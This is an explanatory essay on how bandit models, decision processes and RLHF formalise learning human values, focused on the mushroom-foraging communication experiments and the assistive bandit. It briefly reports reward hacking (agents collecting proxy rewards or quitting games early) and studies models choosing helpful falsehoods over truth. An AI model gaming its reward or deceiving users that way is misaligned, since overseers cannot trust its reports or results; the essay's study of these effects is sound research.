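# What simple bandit models miss about communicating values to AI

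## Bandits, decision processes and the problem of learning what people want

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs some account of what that person wants. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") improves by trial and error, this account is a *reward function*, which assigns each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it. In textbook reinforcement learning, these numbers are given, and the problem is how to collect as much reward as possible. In research on communicating values to AI, the agent does not have the numbers and must first work them out from what people say, choose or rate.

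Much of the theory of how an agent could learn what people want comes from very small models. In these models, one person with unchanging tastes sends one signal, and the agent picks from a short list of options. Researchers have proved a good deal about such models, and the same mathematics describes the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences. Without knowing what the models contain, it is hard even to ask how far these results apply when people talk at length, change their minds or disagree with one another.

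### Why the agent has to learn the reward function

Nobody knows how to write down a full reward function for most tasks that matter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in busy city traffic. A programmer could reward only final success, but success is hard to define, and the agent learns little from a reward it rarely receives. So programmers usually add smaller rewards for steps that tend to go with success. The agent may then collect the smaller rewards and never reach the goal, a failure called reward hacking. The survey mentions agents that did this, and others that quit a game early to avoid possible negative rewards.

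In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls it "effectively impossible" to capture complex human values directly in one reward function. The project is still not hopeless because, as he also points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Someone who could not write a decent summary of a legal contract may still see at once which of two summaries is better.

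People can give an agent evidence about their values by demonstrating a task, correcting the agent halfway through, rating an attempt, comparing two attempts, or explaining in words what they care about. Kaufmann and colleagues list several difficulties with demonstrations, even though these look like the most direct evidence. Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Good demonstrations are not always available, and an agent that learns from them struggles to do better than the demonstrator. People also often demonstrate something other than what they would want a machine to do. Comparisons avoid some of these problems because the person only has to judge. Whatever form the evidence takes, the agent needs an assumption about how that evidence relates to the person's values. It also needs a description of the decisions it will face, which bandits and decision processes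 provide.

### Bandits and regret

Suppose an assistant orders lunch for one person. A simple reward function might give 2 points to a dish for being spicy and take away 1 point if it arrives late. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, use a reward function of this linear kind:

$$R(a, w) = w^{\top}\phi(a)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $\phi(a)$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which features the action has, and $w$ holds the value of each feature. A spicy dish that arrives late scores 2 − 1 = 1. The assistant therefore learns what the person wants by learning $w$, and once it knows $w$, it can score a dish that nobody has ordered before.

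A *bandit* is the simplest setting in which an agent learns from rewards. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and gets a reward, and its choice doesn't affect the options it has later. The lunch assistant faces a bandit if it chooses among the same three restaurants every day and yesterday's order doesn't affect today's options. It can find out how good a restaurant's food is only by ordering there, so it has to divide its days between exploring restaurants it knows little about and exploiting the one that looks best so far.

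*Regret* measures how well the agent manages this. It is the reward lost by comparison with the best available choices. In the notation of Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, if $\mu_k$ is the average reward of arm $k$, $\mu^*$ the average of the best arm, and $T_k(t)$ the number of times the agent has picked arm $k$ by time $t$, then

$$\bar{R}(t) = \sum_k (\mu^* - \mu_k)\, T_k(t)$$

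Suppose the three restaurants are worth 8, 6 and 3 on average. Over ten days, the assistant orders six times from the best, three times from the second-best and once from the worst. Its regret is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. Some regret is unavoidable, because the assistant cannot know which restaurant is best without trying the others.

In a *contextual bandit*, the agent sees some context that affects which option is best before it chooses. The assistant might see the weather before it orders, and learn that soup is welcome on cold days but not on hot ones. *OLIVIA* (2026), a paper on agents that adapt while in use, gives the standard definition, in which the learner observes a context $x$ in each round, chooses an action $a$ and receives a reward for that action, but never learns what the other actions would have earned. The best action is the one with the highest expected reward given the context.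 This rule ignores future rounds because today's soup does not affect tomorrow's weather.

### When choices have consequences

In a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, actions also change the state of the world, so early choices affect later ones. Kaufmann and colleagues define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state given the current state and action, a reward function $R(s, a)$, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

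Deciding whether to cook at home is a small MDP whose state is the contents of the fridge. Suppose cooking tonight is worth −2 because of the effort but leaves a meal worth 5 for tomorrow, while ordering in is worth 1 each evening. With $\gamma = 0.9$, cooking is worth −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5 over the two evenings, and ordering in is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Cooking is the better plan even though it is the worse choice for tonight alone. Researchers call finding such plans *planning*.

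A contextual bandit is an MDP with a single step. Papers on both use *horizon* for the number of decisions considered, but those decisions are related differently. In the bandits of Sumers and colleagues, a horizon of ten means ten situations, none of which depends on what the agent did in the others. In an MDP, it usually means ten decisions in a chain, where a mistake in the second can affect the eighth.

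An MDP assumes that the agent sees the whole state. Often the agent sees only part of it, and the model for that case is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) defines a POMDP as an MDP plus a set of observations and a rule for how likely each observation is, given the hidden state and the action. The agent keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state and summarises everything in the past that matters for its next choice.

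What a person wants can be the hidden part of the state. For example, an assistant might be cooking for a guest who has a 1/2 chance of being vegetarian. It puts out one dish with meat and one without, and the guest takes the one without. If a vegetarian would always do that and any other guest would do it half the time, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the guest is vegetarian rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The assistant now has a reason to plan for a vegetarian, and also a reason to offer another informative choice before it commits to the main course.

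An *assistance game* makes the person a player too. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), whose title is also a name for this kind of game, defines it as a game between a person and a robot with identical payoffs. The reward $R(s, a^{H}, a^{R}; \theta)$ depends on the state $s$, the person's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$, and parameters $\theta$ that encode what the person values. Only the person observes $\theta$, but both players know the prior probability of each possible value. Two people making dinner are in this position if one has a dish in mind and the other doesn't know the recipe. Both want the dish to come out right, so the cook has a reason to make her intentions plain, perhaps by reaching for the onions early where the helper can see, and the helper has a reason to watch. The shared reward makes both teaching and learning worthwhile, so nobody has to program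 them as separate goals.

Shah and colleagues (2020) showed that if the person's way of acting is fixed, finding the assistant's best response in an assistance game amounts to solving a POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) builds on this result. If the person also sends only one message, after which the assistant makes a series of independent choices alone, the problem reduces to the contextual bandit that Sumers and colleagues used in their mushroom-foraging experiment.

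### Training chatbots as a one-step problem

The small models matter more because they describe *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) as well as lunches and mushrooms. RLHF trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. In the standard version, developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate good answers written by people. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning makes answers that score well on the reward model more likely.

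*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), illustrates the comparisons with a real pair of answers. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One language model replied with just "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The user preferred the longer answer. A rater's interface may also record how strong the preference is. Lambert describes scales of five or eight points that run from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, though developers commonly keep only which answer was better when they train the reward model.

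A preference is not yet a number, and the *Bradley–Terry model* supplies the missing link. It assumes that the chance of preferring one output to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If the answer about Ramaphosa has a reward of 2 and the answer about Zuma a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and under the formula raters should pick the Ramaphosa answer with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. With equal rewards the probability is 0.5, and with a difference of 3 it is about 0.95. Training reverses this calculation by searching for the reward function that makes the raters' actual comparisons most probable. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, so comparisons can determine the difference between two answers' rewards but not whether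 either answer is good. Lambert makes the same point in practical terms, noting that the preferred answer in a pair need not be correct.

The Bradley–Terry formula is also a simple model of how people choose. It is the two-option case, with $\beta = 1$, of the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which a person chooses option $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r_i}$. A higher $\beta$ means the person chooses better options more reliably. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 3 increases the chance of choosing the better of the two answers above from 73% to 95%, while at $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random.

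Single-turn RLHF is a contextual bandit. The prompt is the context, the whole response is the action, however long it is, and the process ends once the reward model scores the response. Liu and colleagues write that many RLHF methods simplify the full MDP in this way and treat prompts as independent of one another. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) formalize single-turn RLHF as a decision process with a horizon of one, then go on to train models on whole conversations. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) call single-turn training a "degenerate" MDP, with one starting state and one action, after which the process always ends.

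The match needs two qualifications. An ordinary bandit pays out a number, whereas raters only say which of two responses they prefer, so the exact name for the feedback stage is a *dueling* bandit, one in which the agent tries two arms and hears which won. And developers do not simply maximise the learned reward. They subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

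Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL is a standard measure of how much their answers differ, and $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the model may drift towards answers that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The penalty changes the objective, but the problem still has only one step.

Writing a response can also be described as an MDP, because a language model produces one token (roughly a word or part of one) at a time, and each token affects the next. Kaufmann and colleagues set out this description too. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives at the end. Both descriptions are correct. The bandit version is attractive because adding a token to a text has a perfectly predictable result, so the agent doesn't need to learn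 how its environment responds. That permits simpler training methods, such as direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model from the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model.

The equivalence covers models that give one answer and stop. Zhang and colleagues use a POMDP with many steps to model the training of agents that search the web, run programs and react to the results. They describe research as moving toward this kind of training and away from fixed sets of preferences. The bandit still accurately models single-turn preference training, but that is only one part of how developers now train their systems.

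### Why researchers choose small models

A simple model can be useful even to someone who cares only about complicated cases. Sumers and colleagues chose a contextual bandit because it separates learning a reward function from planning. Suppose an assistant shops for a family for a week and leaves the fridge empty on Friday. We can't tell from the empty fridge whether the assistant misjudged what the family likes to eat or knew and planned the shopping badly. A contextual bandit has only one step, so it requires no planning. The agent estimates the reward of each option and picks the one with the highest estimate, so a bad choice points to a bad estimate.

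Small models also allow proofs. In an ordinary bandit, every strategy will, in some cases, suffer regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of time, and some known strategies do no worse than that. Chan and colleagues could therefore compare an assistance problem with a known standard. They considered a person who already knows which arm is best and, despite occasional slips, picks it more often than any other, and an assistant that sees only the picks. If the assistant always chooses the person's most frequent pick, its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game goes on. By this measure, helping someone who knows what they want is easier than working alone and seeing the rewards.

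Proofs about bandits can carry over to harder settings. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyses RLHF as a contextual bandit with the penalty described above, an objective close to the one developers use. Kaufmann and colleagues trace how theorists adapted algorithms for dueling bandits to problems with changing states. They add that nearly all of this theory assumes that the true reward function, or the true model of the person's feedback, is among the candidates the learner considers. The guarantees therefore depend partly on what people value and how they give feedback.

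Computation and money are also constraints. Laidlaw and colleagues note that acting well while uncertain about the reward function is generally considered intractable, which is one reason earlier studies of assistance games mostly kept to small grid worlds and about ten possible goals or fewer. The world that Sumers and colleagues built has nine actions, three of them available at a time, which gives 84 possible situations. A computer can check every one of them for the best thing to say, and volunteers recruited online can do the same task. By contrast, Lambert estimates that even a smaller contract with a supplier of preference data for a commercial language model costs around half a million US dollars, with deliveries spread over weeks and much of the data in the early batches unusable.

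None of these reasons requires anyone to believe that real people resemble the person in the model. They do require the modeller to settle a number of things before the agent learns anything. Individual papers relax one or another of them. Sumers and colleagues, for instance, also study an agent that does not know how many future choices the speaker had in mind. In its plainest form, though, the small model fixes the following in advance:

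- The agent and the person both know the full set of options.
- They attach the same meaning to every word or signal.
- The agent knows how rational the person is, often as a single value of $\beta$.
- The person sends one message, or keeps to one type of signal such as comparisons.
- There is one person, or one reward function that stands for everybody who gives feedback.
- That reward function stays constant, whatever the agent does.
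- The person can judge the outcome of an action as soon as the agent has taken it.

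## One message to an agent that must choose alone

Sumers and colleagues modeled a guide who knows what every mushroom in a forest is worth and a tourist who does not. The guide sees the first patch the tourist will visit and sends one message. The tourist, who stands for the AI system, then picks one mushroom there and one from each later patch without further help. The model makes nearly all the simplifying assumptions listed above, so one can calculate exactly what the guide should say and how much the tourist should infer from it.

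The guide can send an *instruction*, which names an action to take, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", or a *description*, which states the value of a feature, such as "spotted is +1". Much earlier work on language and machines dealt only with instructions. Sumers and colleagues asked when a person who cares about the result would do better to give a description.

### The mushrooms and the listener

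Each mushroom has one colour and one texture, and its value is the sum of their values, as in the linear reward function of the previous section.

| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Green (+2)** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Red (0)** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Blue (−2)** | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Each of the 84 possible patches holds three different mushrooms. A tourist who knew every weight would average 1.75 points a patch, and one who picked at random would average 0. The horizon $H$ is the number of patches on the itinerary, including the one the guide can see. The patches are independent.

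A *literal listener* uses only what the words say. Given an instruction, it takes the named mushroom if the patch has one and otherwise picks at random. Given a description, it rules out every set of weights $w$ that contradicts the message $u$ and leaves the others as likely as they were:

$$L_0(w \mid u) \propto \delta_u(w)\, P(w)$$

Here $\delta_u(w)$ is 1 if the message is true of the weights $w$ and 0 if it is false. Before the message, the listener considers every whole number from −2 to +2 equally likely for each feature, so a feature the message leaves out keeps an expected value of 0. The listener adds up the expected values of each mushroom's features and chooses by the Boltzmann-rational rule with $\beta = 3$, so it usually takes the one with the highest total.

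### What the guide should say

The guide wants the tourist to collect as much reward as possible. The present value of a message is the reward the tourist can expect in the visible patch $s$ after hearing it:

$$U_{\text{present}} = \sum_{a \in s} R(a, w)\; \pi_L(a \mid u, s)$$

where $\pi_L(a \mid u, s)$ is the probability that the listener takes mushroom $a$. The future value is the average of this quantity over all 84 patches. With $H$ patches on the itinerary, one is visible and $H - 1$ are not, so the value of the message per patch is

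$$U(u \mid w, s, H) = \frac{1}{H}\, U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

Suppose the visible patch contains a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). For simplicity, assume the listener always takes the mushroom that looks best and breaks ties at random.

"Take the spotted red mushroom" earns 1 point in this patch. Of the 84 patches, 28 contain that mushroom. In the other 56, the tourist picks at random from mushrooms that average −1/8, so the message's future value is (28 − 7)/84 = 0.25. "Spotted is +1" leads to the same mushroom in this patch but also helps in others. The tourist averages 1 point in the 64 patches with a spotted mushroom and −0.5 from random picks in the other 20, so the future value is (64 − 10)/84 = 0.64. "Green is +2" doesn't help in this patch, which has no green mushrooms, so the tourist guesses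 and averages −0.67. Over all patches, its future value is (128 − 20)/84 = 1.29.

| Message | Present | Future | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.29 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

For a single patch, the instruction and the description of spots are equally good. For two or three patches, the guide should describe spots. For four, she should describe green, a colour the tourist cannot see in front of him. This loses 1.67 points in the visible patch but gains 0.64 in each of the other three, for a slight net gain.

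On some patches, the best message goes through a middle stage as the horizon grows. If the striped red mushroom were solid red, the best message at $H = 3$ would be the warning "blue is −2", worth 0.81 a patch against 0.76 for spots and 0.75 for green. It keeps the tourist from picking the worst mushroom on this patch and is also useful on others. Sumers and colleagues saw the same order in their simulated example, where the speaker began with the spotted red mushroom, moved to blue as the horizon lengthened, and ended with green.

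They then repeated the calculation for every starting patch and for horizons from 1 to 10, with speakers who could use only one kind of message. At $H = 1$, instructions reached the maximum of 1.75, since the guide can always name the best mushroom in view. Descriptions came close, because with only three mushrooms a single feature often identifies the best one. The advantage of instructions at short horizons was larger when each patch held five mushrooms. At longer horizons, descriptions did much better. Even the best instruction for unseen patches, "take the spotted green mushroom", has a future value of only 0.75, because two patches in three do not contain that mushroom.

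Part of this result comes from the literal listener choosing at random when it cannot carry out an instruction. A human tourist told to take the spotted red mushroom would probably not do that in a patch without one. He would guess that the guide had a reason for rejecting the other two, and look for a spotted one.

### Reading more into a message than it says

A *pragmatic listener* makes that kind of guess by asking why the speaker chose those words. Sumers and colleagues took the idea from the rational speech acts framework, a family of models in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that she left a few, because she could have said "all" and didn't. In the mushroom model the listener runs the speaker's decision backwards. It asks, for each possible set of weights, how likely a helpful guide would have been to send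 this message:

$$L_1(w \mid u, s, H) \propto P(w)\, S_1(u \mid s, H, w)$$

$S_1$ is the speaker, who picks messages by the Boltzmann-rational rule according to their value $U$.

Suppose the instruction is again "take the spotted red mushroom", from a guide who is thinking only of the visible patch. The patch also holds a striped red mushroom, so the guide must value spots above stripes. If both values are whole numbers from −2 to +2, ten pairs are possible, and across them the spotted value averages +1 and the striped value −1. From this one comparison the listener infers "spotted +1, striped −1", which happens to be correct. If it then takes spotted mushrooms where it can and avoids striped ones, the future value of the instruction rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The listener could learn more from the solid blue mushroom, which the guide also passed over.

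How far such an inference should reach depends on how far ahead the guide was looking. A guide thinking of one patch has only said that the spotted red mushroom beats two poor alternatives. If she had many patches in mind, the same words would suggest that it is among the best in the forest, which it is not. An agent could simply assume a horizon. With a short one it generalises cautiously, and with a long one it may read a lesson into a passing remark, one of the risks of treating every speaker as a teacher. Sumers and colleagues proposed that the agent work out the horizon and the weights together:

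$$L_1(w \mid u, s) \propto P(w) \sum_H P(H)\, S_1(u \mid s, H, w)$$

This is possible because the kind of message is evidence about the horizon. To isolate that part of the inference, suppose the guide can say only "take the spotted red mushroom" or "spotted is +1", the weights are the true ones, and horizons of 1 and 4 are equally likely beforehand. At $H = 1$ the messages are equally valuable, and she picks each half the time. At $H = 4$ the instruction is worth 0.44 and the description 0.73, so a guide with $\beta = 3$ gives the instruction only 29% of the time. By Bayes' rule, hearing the instruction raises the probability of the short horizon from 50% to 63%, and hearing the description lowers it to 41%. The listener can then generalise narrowly from instructions and more widely from descriptions, even though no one has told it which kind of help it is getting.

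### The experiment with human guides

To see whether people talk this way, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to play the guide. They kept data from the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 messages. The itinerary showed the visible patch plus zero, one or three unknown ones. Participants built each message from drop-down menus, which offered nine instructions and 16 descriptions. The researchers left "red", "solid" and the value 0 out of the descriptions to make choosing a description easier. Participants never saw what the tourists did with the advice, so they had only their own sense of what would help.

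The guides behaved much as the model predicted. They favoured instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when the tourist was visiting several, and nearly all of them used both. The change from one patch to two was large, while the change from two to four was much smaller but still statistically significant.

The researchers next gave the human messages to different listeners and calculated the average reward each would earn over all 84 patches. They also used the messages to give a head start to an agent that learns from experience using Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method. The agent draws one plausible set of weights from its current beliefs, acts as if those weights were true, and uses the reward it gets to update its beliefs. Regret here is the total over 25 picks.

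| Listener | Future reward per patch | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, told H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon did slightly better on future reward than the one that was told it, which is odd because extra information should not hurt. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed model of the person and the person's behavior. By their account, the guides did not follow the theory exactly even when the experimenters had fixed the horizon, and the listener that was less sure of the horizon was less affected by this. But the gap is only 0.01, and the order is reversed on regret. It is safer to conclude that not knowing the horizon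 reduced the agent's performance very little.

Most of the fall in regret came from having a message at all. A literal reading reduced regret from 12.14 to 10.23, and the best pragmatic reading reduced it by another 0.81. The literal listener did worse because it followed instructions too rigidly. In 57% of the instructions, the guide named a mushroom that was not among the best in the forest, usually because the patch had nothing better. The literal listener kept taking that mushroom whenever it appeared, even after its own experience suggested that others were better. The size of these reductions should not be taken too seriously because, as the researchers point out, they chose the simulation's settings arbitrarily, and noisier rewards would have made advice more valuable.

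Two features of the test favour the pragmatic listeners. First, the researchers set the speaker's $\beta$ to 3 because that value gave the best results on these same messages. This matters little, since the two main pragmatic listeners scored at least 0.85 at every value from 1 to 10, above the literal listener's 0.79. Second, and more importantly, the experimenters assigned the values to participants, quizzed them on those values, and let them look up the full table at any time. The experiment therefore tests how people communicate values they already have as numbers, which is much easier than expressing their own preferences.

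### True descriptions and useful exaggerations

The model got one thing plainly wrong. It predicted that guides would exaggerate, and they hardly ever did.

The prediction follows from the listener's noise. In the patch worked through above, a listener with $\beta = 3$ that hears "spotted is +1" takes the spotted red mushroom 91% of the time, and the message is worth 0.77. If it hears the false message "spotted is +2", it takes the mushroom more than 99% of the time, and the message is worth 0.99. A guide who cares only about the tourist's reward should therefore exaggerate.

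Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, had already found this in simulation. They used the same weights, with shapes in place of textures, and compared speakers with different aims. A speaker that aimed only to give the listener accurate beliefs always told the truth, but it chose among true messages at random and earned 0.54 points a patch. A speaker that aimed to increase the listener's reward earned 1.28 in the visible patch and told the truth only 36% of the time. Its exaggerations didn't help elsewhere, and across all patches its messages were worth 0.52, slightly less than random truths. When the researchers had this speaker address all nine options at once, it became more truthful (53%) and its messages were worth 0.95 across patches. Without noise in its choices, it always told the truth and settled on "green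 is 2". So in this model, a long horizon can make a speaker honest even if it places no value on truth itself.

The same paper explains why nobody had separated these aims before. The usual laboratory game of communication has one correct object and several wrong ones. Sumers and colleagues reproduced such a game within their bandit and found that all their speakers behaved identically, because whatever gives the listener a true belief also leads them to the right object. Speakers who aim for truth and speakers who aim for usefulness behave differently only when every option has some value, as in a bandit.

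In the 2022 experiment, people usually sent the true description even when exaggerating would have earned more. The researchers excluded people who failed to choose the true value in special test trials, but this doesn't explain the result. Those trials offered a choice between −1 and +1, and the true value was also the useful one, so someone who exaggerated to help would have passed. The button for sending a description was marked "Teach Them", which may have had some influence.

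This honesty made the pragmatic listener worse at understanding descriptions. It allowed for exaggeration, so after "spotted is +1" it still gave +2 a substantial probability. Pragmatic inference gained 0.42 points over a literal reading on each of the 1,203 instructions and lost 0.07 on each of the 1,569 descriptions, so the overall gain of 0.15 came entirely from instructions. Based on these figures, an agent that interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.97, better than any listener in the study.

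The obvious repair is a speaker who cares about both things. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, connected it to an old dispute in the philosophy of language. Paul Grice had held that cooperative speakers try to be truthful and also to be relevant, and later writers disagreed about what happens when these conflict. People asked for the time often round to the nearest five minutes, for example, yet they give the exact minute to someone who is setting a watch. In the model, relevance is the reward the listener can expect in its current patch, and truthfulness is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one:

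$$U = \lambda\, U_{\text{relevance}} + (1 - \lambda)\, U_{\text{truth}}$$

In the first of the researchers' two experiments, participants weighed truth and relevance together. In the second, where the two conflicted, participants traded one against the other by degrees and gave neither absolute priority. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, part of a code library that formalizes theories of language, lists the fitted weights. When participants were not told which to put first, $\lambda$ was 0.55 if they chose freely among 30 messages and 0.75 if they judged particular messages. Asking people to put truth first lowered these weights to 0.35 and 0.15, and asking them to put relevance first raised them to 0.85 and 0.90. The weight of 0.55 accounts for the missing exaggerations. In the patch above, "spotted is +2" gains 0.21 in relevance and loses 2 in truthfulness, so it beats the true description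 only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.90. A weight of 0.55 does not mean that people are 55% concerned with relevance, because points of reward and a score of ±1 are different units.

People were more willing to say something false when the only alternative was to say nothing. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) describes the second experiment, in which participants moved a slider between saying a given sentence and staying silent. Left to decide for themselves, people became more willing to say a false sentence the more it would help. For instance, "Red is +1" is false, but it steers a tourist away from a bad blue mushroom. The 2022 guides may therefore have been honest partly because their menus usually offered a description that was both true and useful. An agent that took every description literally would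 be relying on its users always having such a description available.

Liu, Sumers and their co-authors then had language models from early 2024 play the guide. The two models they could test before and after RLHF were more truthful and more helpful after it. Several models became more inclined towards helpful falsehoods when asked to reason before answering; the fitted $\lambda$ of the chat version of LLaMA 2 rose from 0.68 to 0.90. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo always told the truth when they could choose their own message. When GPT-4 Turbo could only send a given sentence or stay silent, it refused false sentences by default. When told to care only about being helpful, it endorsed some of them, and its pattern of answers came to resemble that of people who had received no such instruction. These models are long out of date, but the test can measure how a system balances truthfulness and helpfulness,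 which developers often treat as a single aim.

### The limits the authors name

Sumers and colleagues list the preference for truth among the limitations of their 2022 model, along with its assumption that the meanings of words are already known. The guide and the tourist agree on what "spotted" refers to and what a value of +1 means, and the menus guarantee that every message is on the list. Outside the experiment, someone first has to turn ordinary sentences into features. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) uses a language model for this in a flight-booking task, with messages typed by real users, such as "american or delta prefered". The language model marks which features of a flight matter to the user, and the learner starts from those marks. The user no longer needs to know the agent's list of features, but the agent now depends on the language model interpreting the message correctly.

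A bandit also leaves out how early choices can affect later ones. If the model included this, the guide would have to consider how well the tourist plans, and she would have more kinds of things to say. She might describe how the world works ("mushrooms don't grow back once you pick them") or give instructions at different levels of detail. The researchers add that instructions may remain the better choice when the agent has no need to act alone, or when what a person wants depends on the order of events, such as tasting the mildest mushroom first. A fixed value for each mushroom can't express a preference about order.

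Finally, the guide speaks only once. The tourist cannot ask what she meant, and she cannot correct him if he picks a blue mushroom. Sumers and colleagues note that their model leaves out more natural cases, which include multiple messages, two-way dialogue, and talk interleaved with action.

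## What an assistant can learn from a person's choices

The guide in the mushroom forest could put her values into words, but people often reveal what they want through actions, such as picking a restaurant or steering a robot around a room. An assistant can learn from these choices. Each choice both earns a reward and provides information, and the one with the highest reward may not be the most informative.

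### Acting well and teaching well

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses office supplies to illustrate the conflict. A person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then works alone and can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. The robot initially treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

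Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, even though her own items are then never worth more than two of the item she prefers.

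The same paper tests the idea on a grid where some areas are worth more than others. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half, and then the robot started from a random place and acted alone. It inferred the rewards with a standard method that assumes the demonstrator acts roughly optimally for herself. In the paper's illustration, which has two valuable areas, an expert demonstration went straight to the more valuable one and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that area's location. An instructive demonstration visited both. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with either three or ten features, instructive demonstrations gave the robot lower regret and more accurate estimates of the rewards than expert ones did.

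The simulated teacher chose its path knowing how the robot learned, an advantage that people may lack. The experiment therefore measures what a well-informed teacher could gain, but does not show whether people teach this way. A follow-up test varied how close to optimal the robot expected the person to be, and regret was lowest at a middle value. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfection cannot tell apart the many reward functions that would make the same path best.

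### A person who is still learning

Both examples assume that the person knows her own reward function. Lawrence Chan, the first author of the assistive bandit paper, found this assumption very strange. In a later review, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, he gives the example of durian, a fruit that people either love or hate, though it's hard to predict which without tasting it. Chan and colleagues therefore modeled a person who learns her preferences only by experiencing the results.

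Suppose an assistant orders lunch for someone who has just moved to a new city. Each day goes as follows:

1. She suggests a restaurant, based on the earlier orders and how much she enjoyed them.
2. The assistant orders from that restaurant or from a different one.
3. She eats the meal and finds out how good it is. The assistant never does; it sees only her suggestions and its own orders.

Both want her to enjoy her lunches as much as possible over the whole period, and the average quality of each restaurant stays the same.

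If she already knew the city, the assistant could simply order from the restaurant she suggests most often, with the fixed limit on regret described earlier. Proposition 1 of the paper gives a formula for that limit. If $f_i$ is how often she suggests restaurant $i$ and $f^*$ is how often she suggests the best one, and her suggestions on different days are independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{R}(t)] \le \sum_{i} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f^*} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}$$

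where the sum runs over the other restaurants. Take the restaurants worth 8, 6 and 3. If she suggests them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the assistant's expected regret never exceeds about 63 points, whether it orders for a month or for decades. If her suggestions split 40%, 35% and 25%, the limit rises to about 1,480, because the assistant may need a long time to see which restaurant is ahead.

Proposition 3 extends the idea to suggestions that need not be independent. If the person suggests the best restaurant most often, copying her most frequent suggestion is *consistent*, meaning that average regret per day shrinks towards zero. Proposition 4 shows that the same policy can fail when she is still learning.

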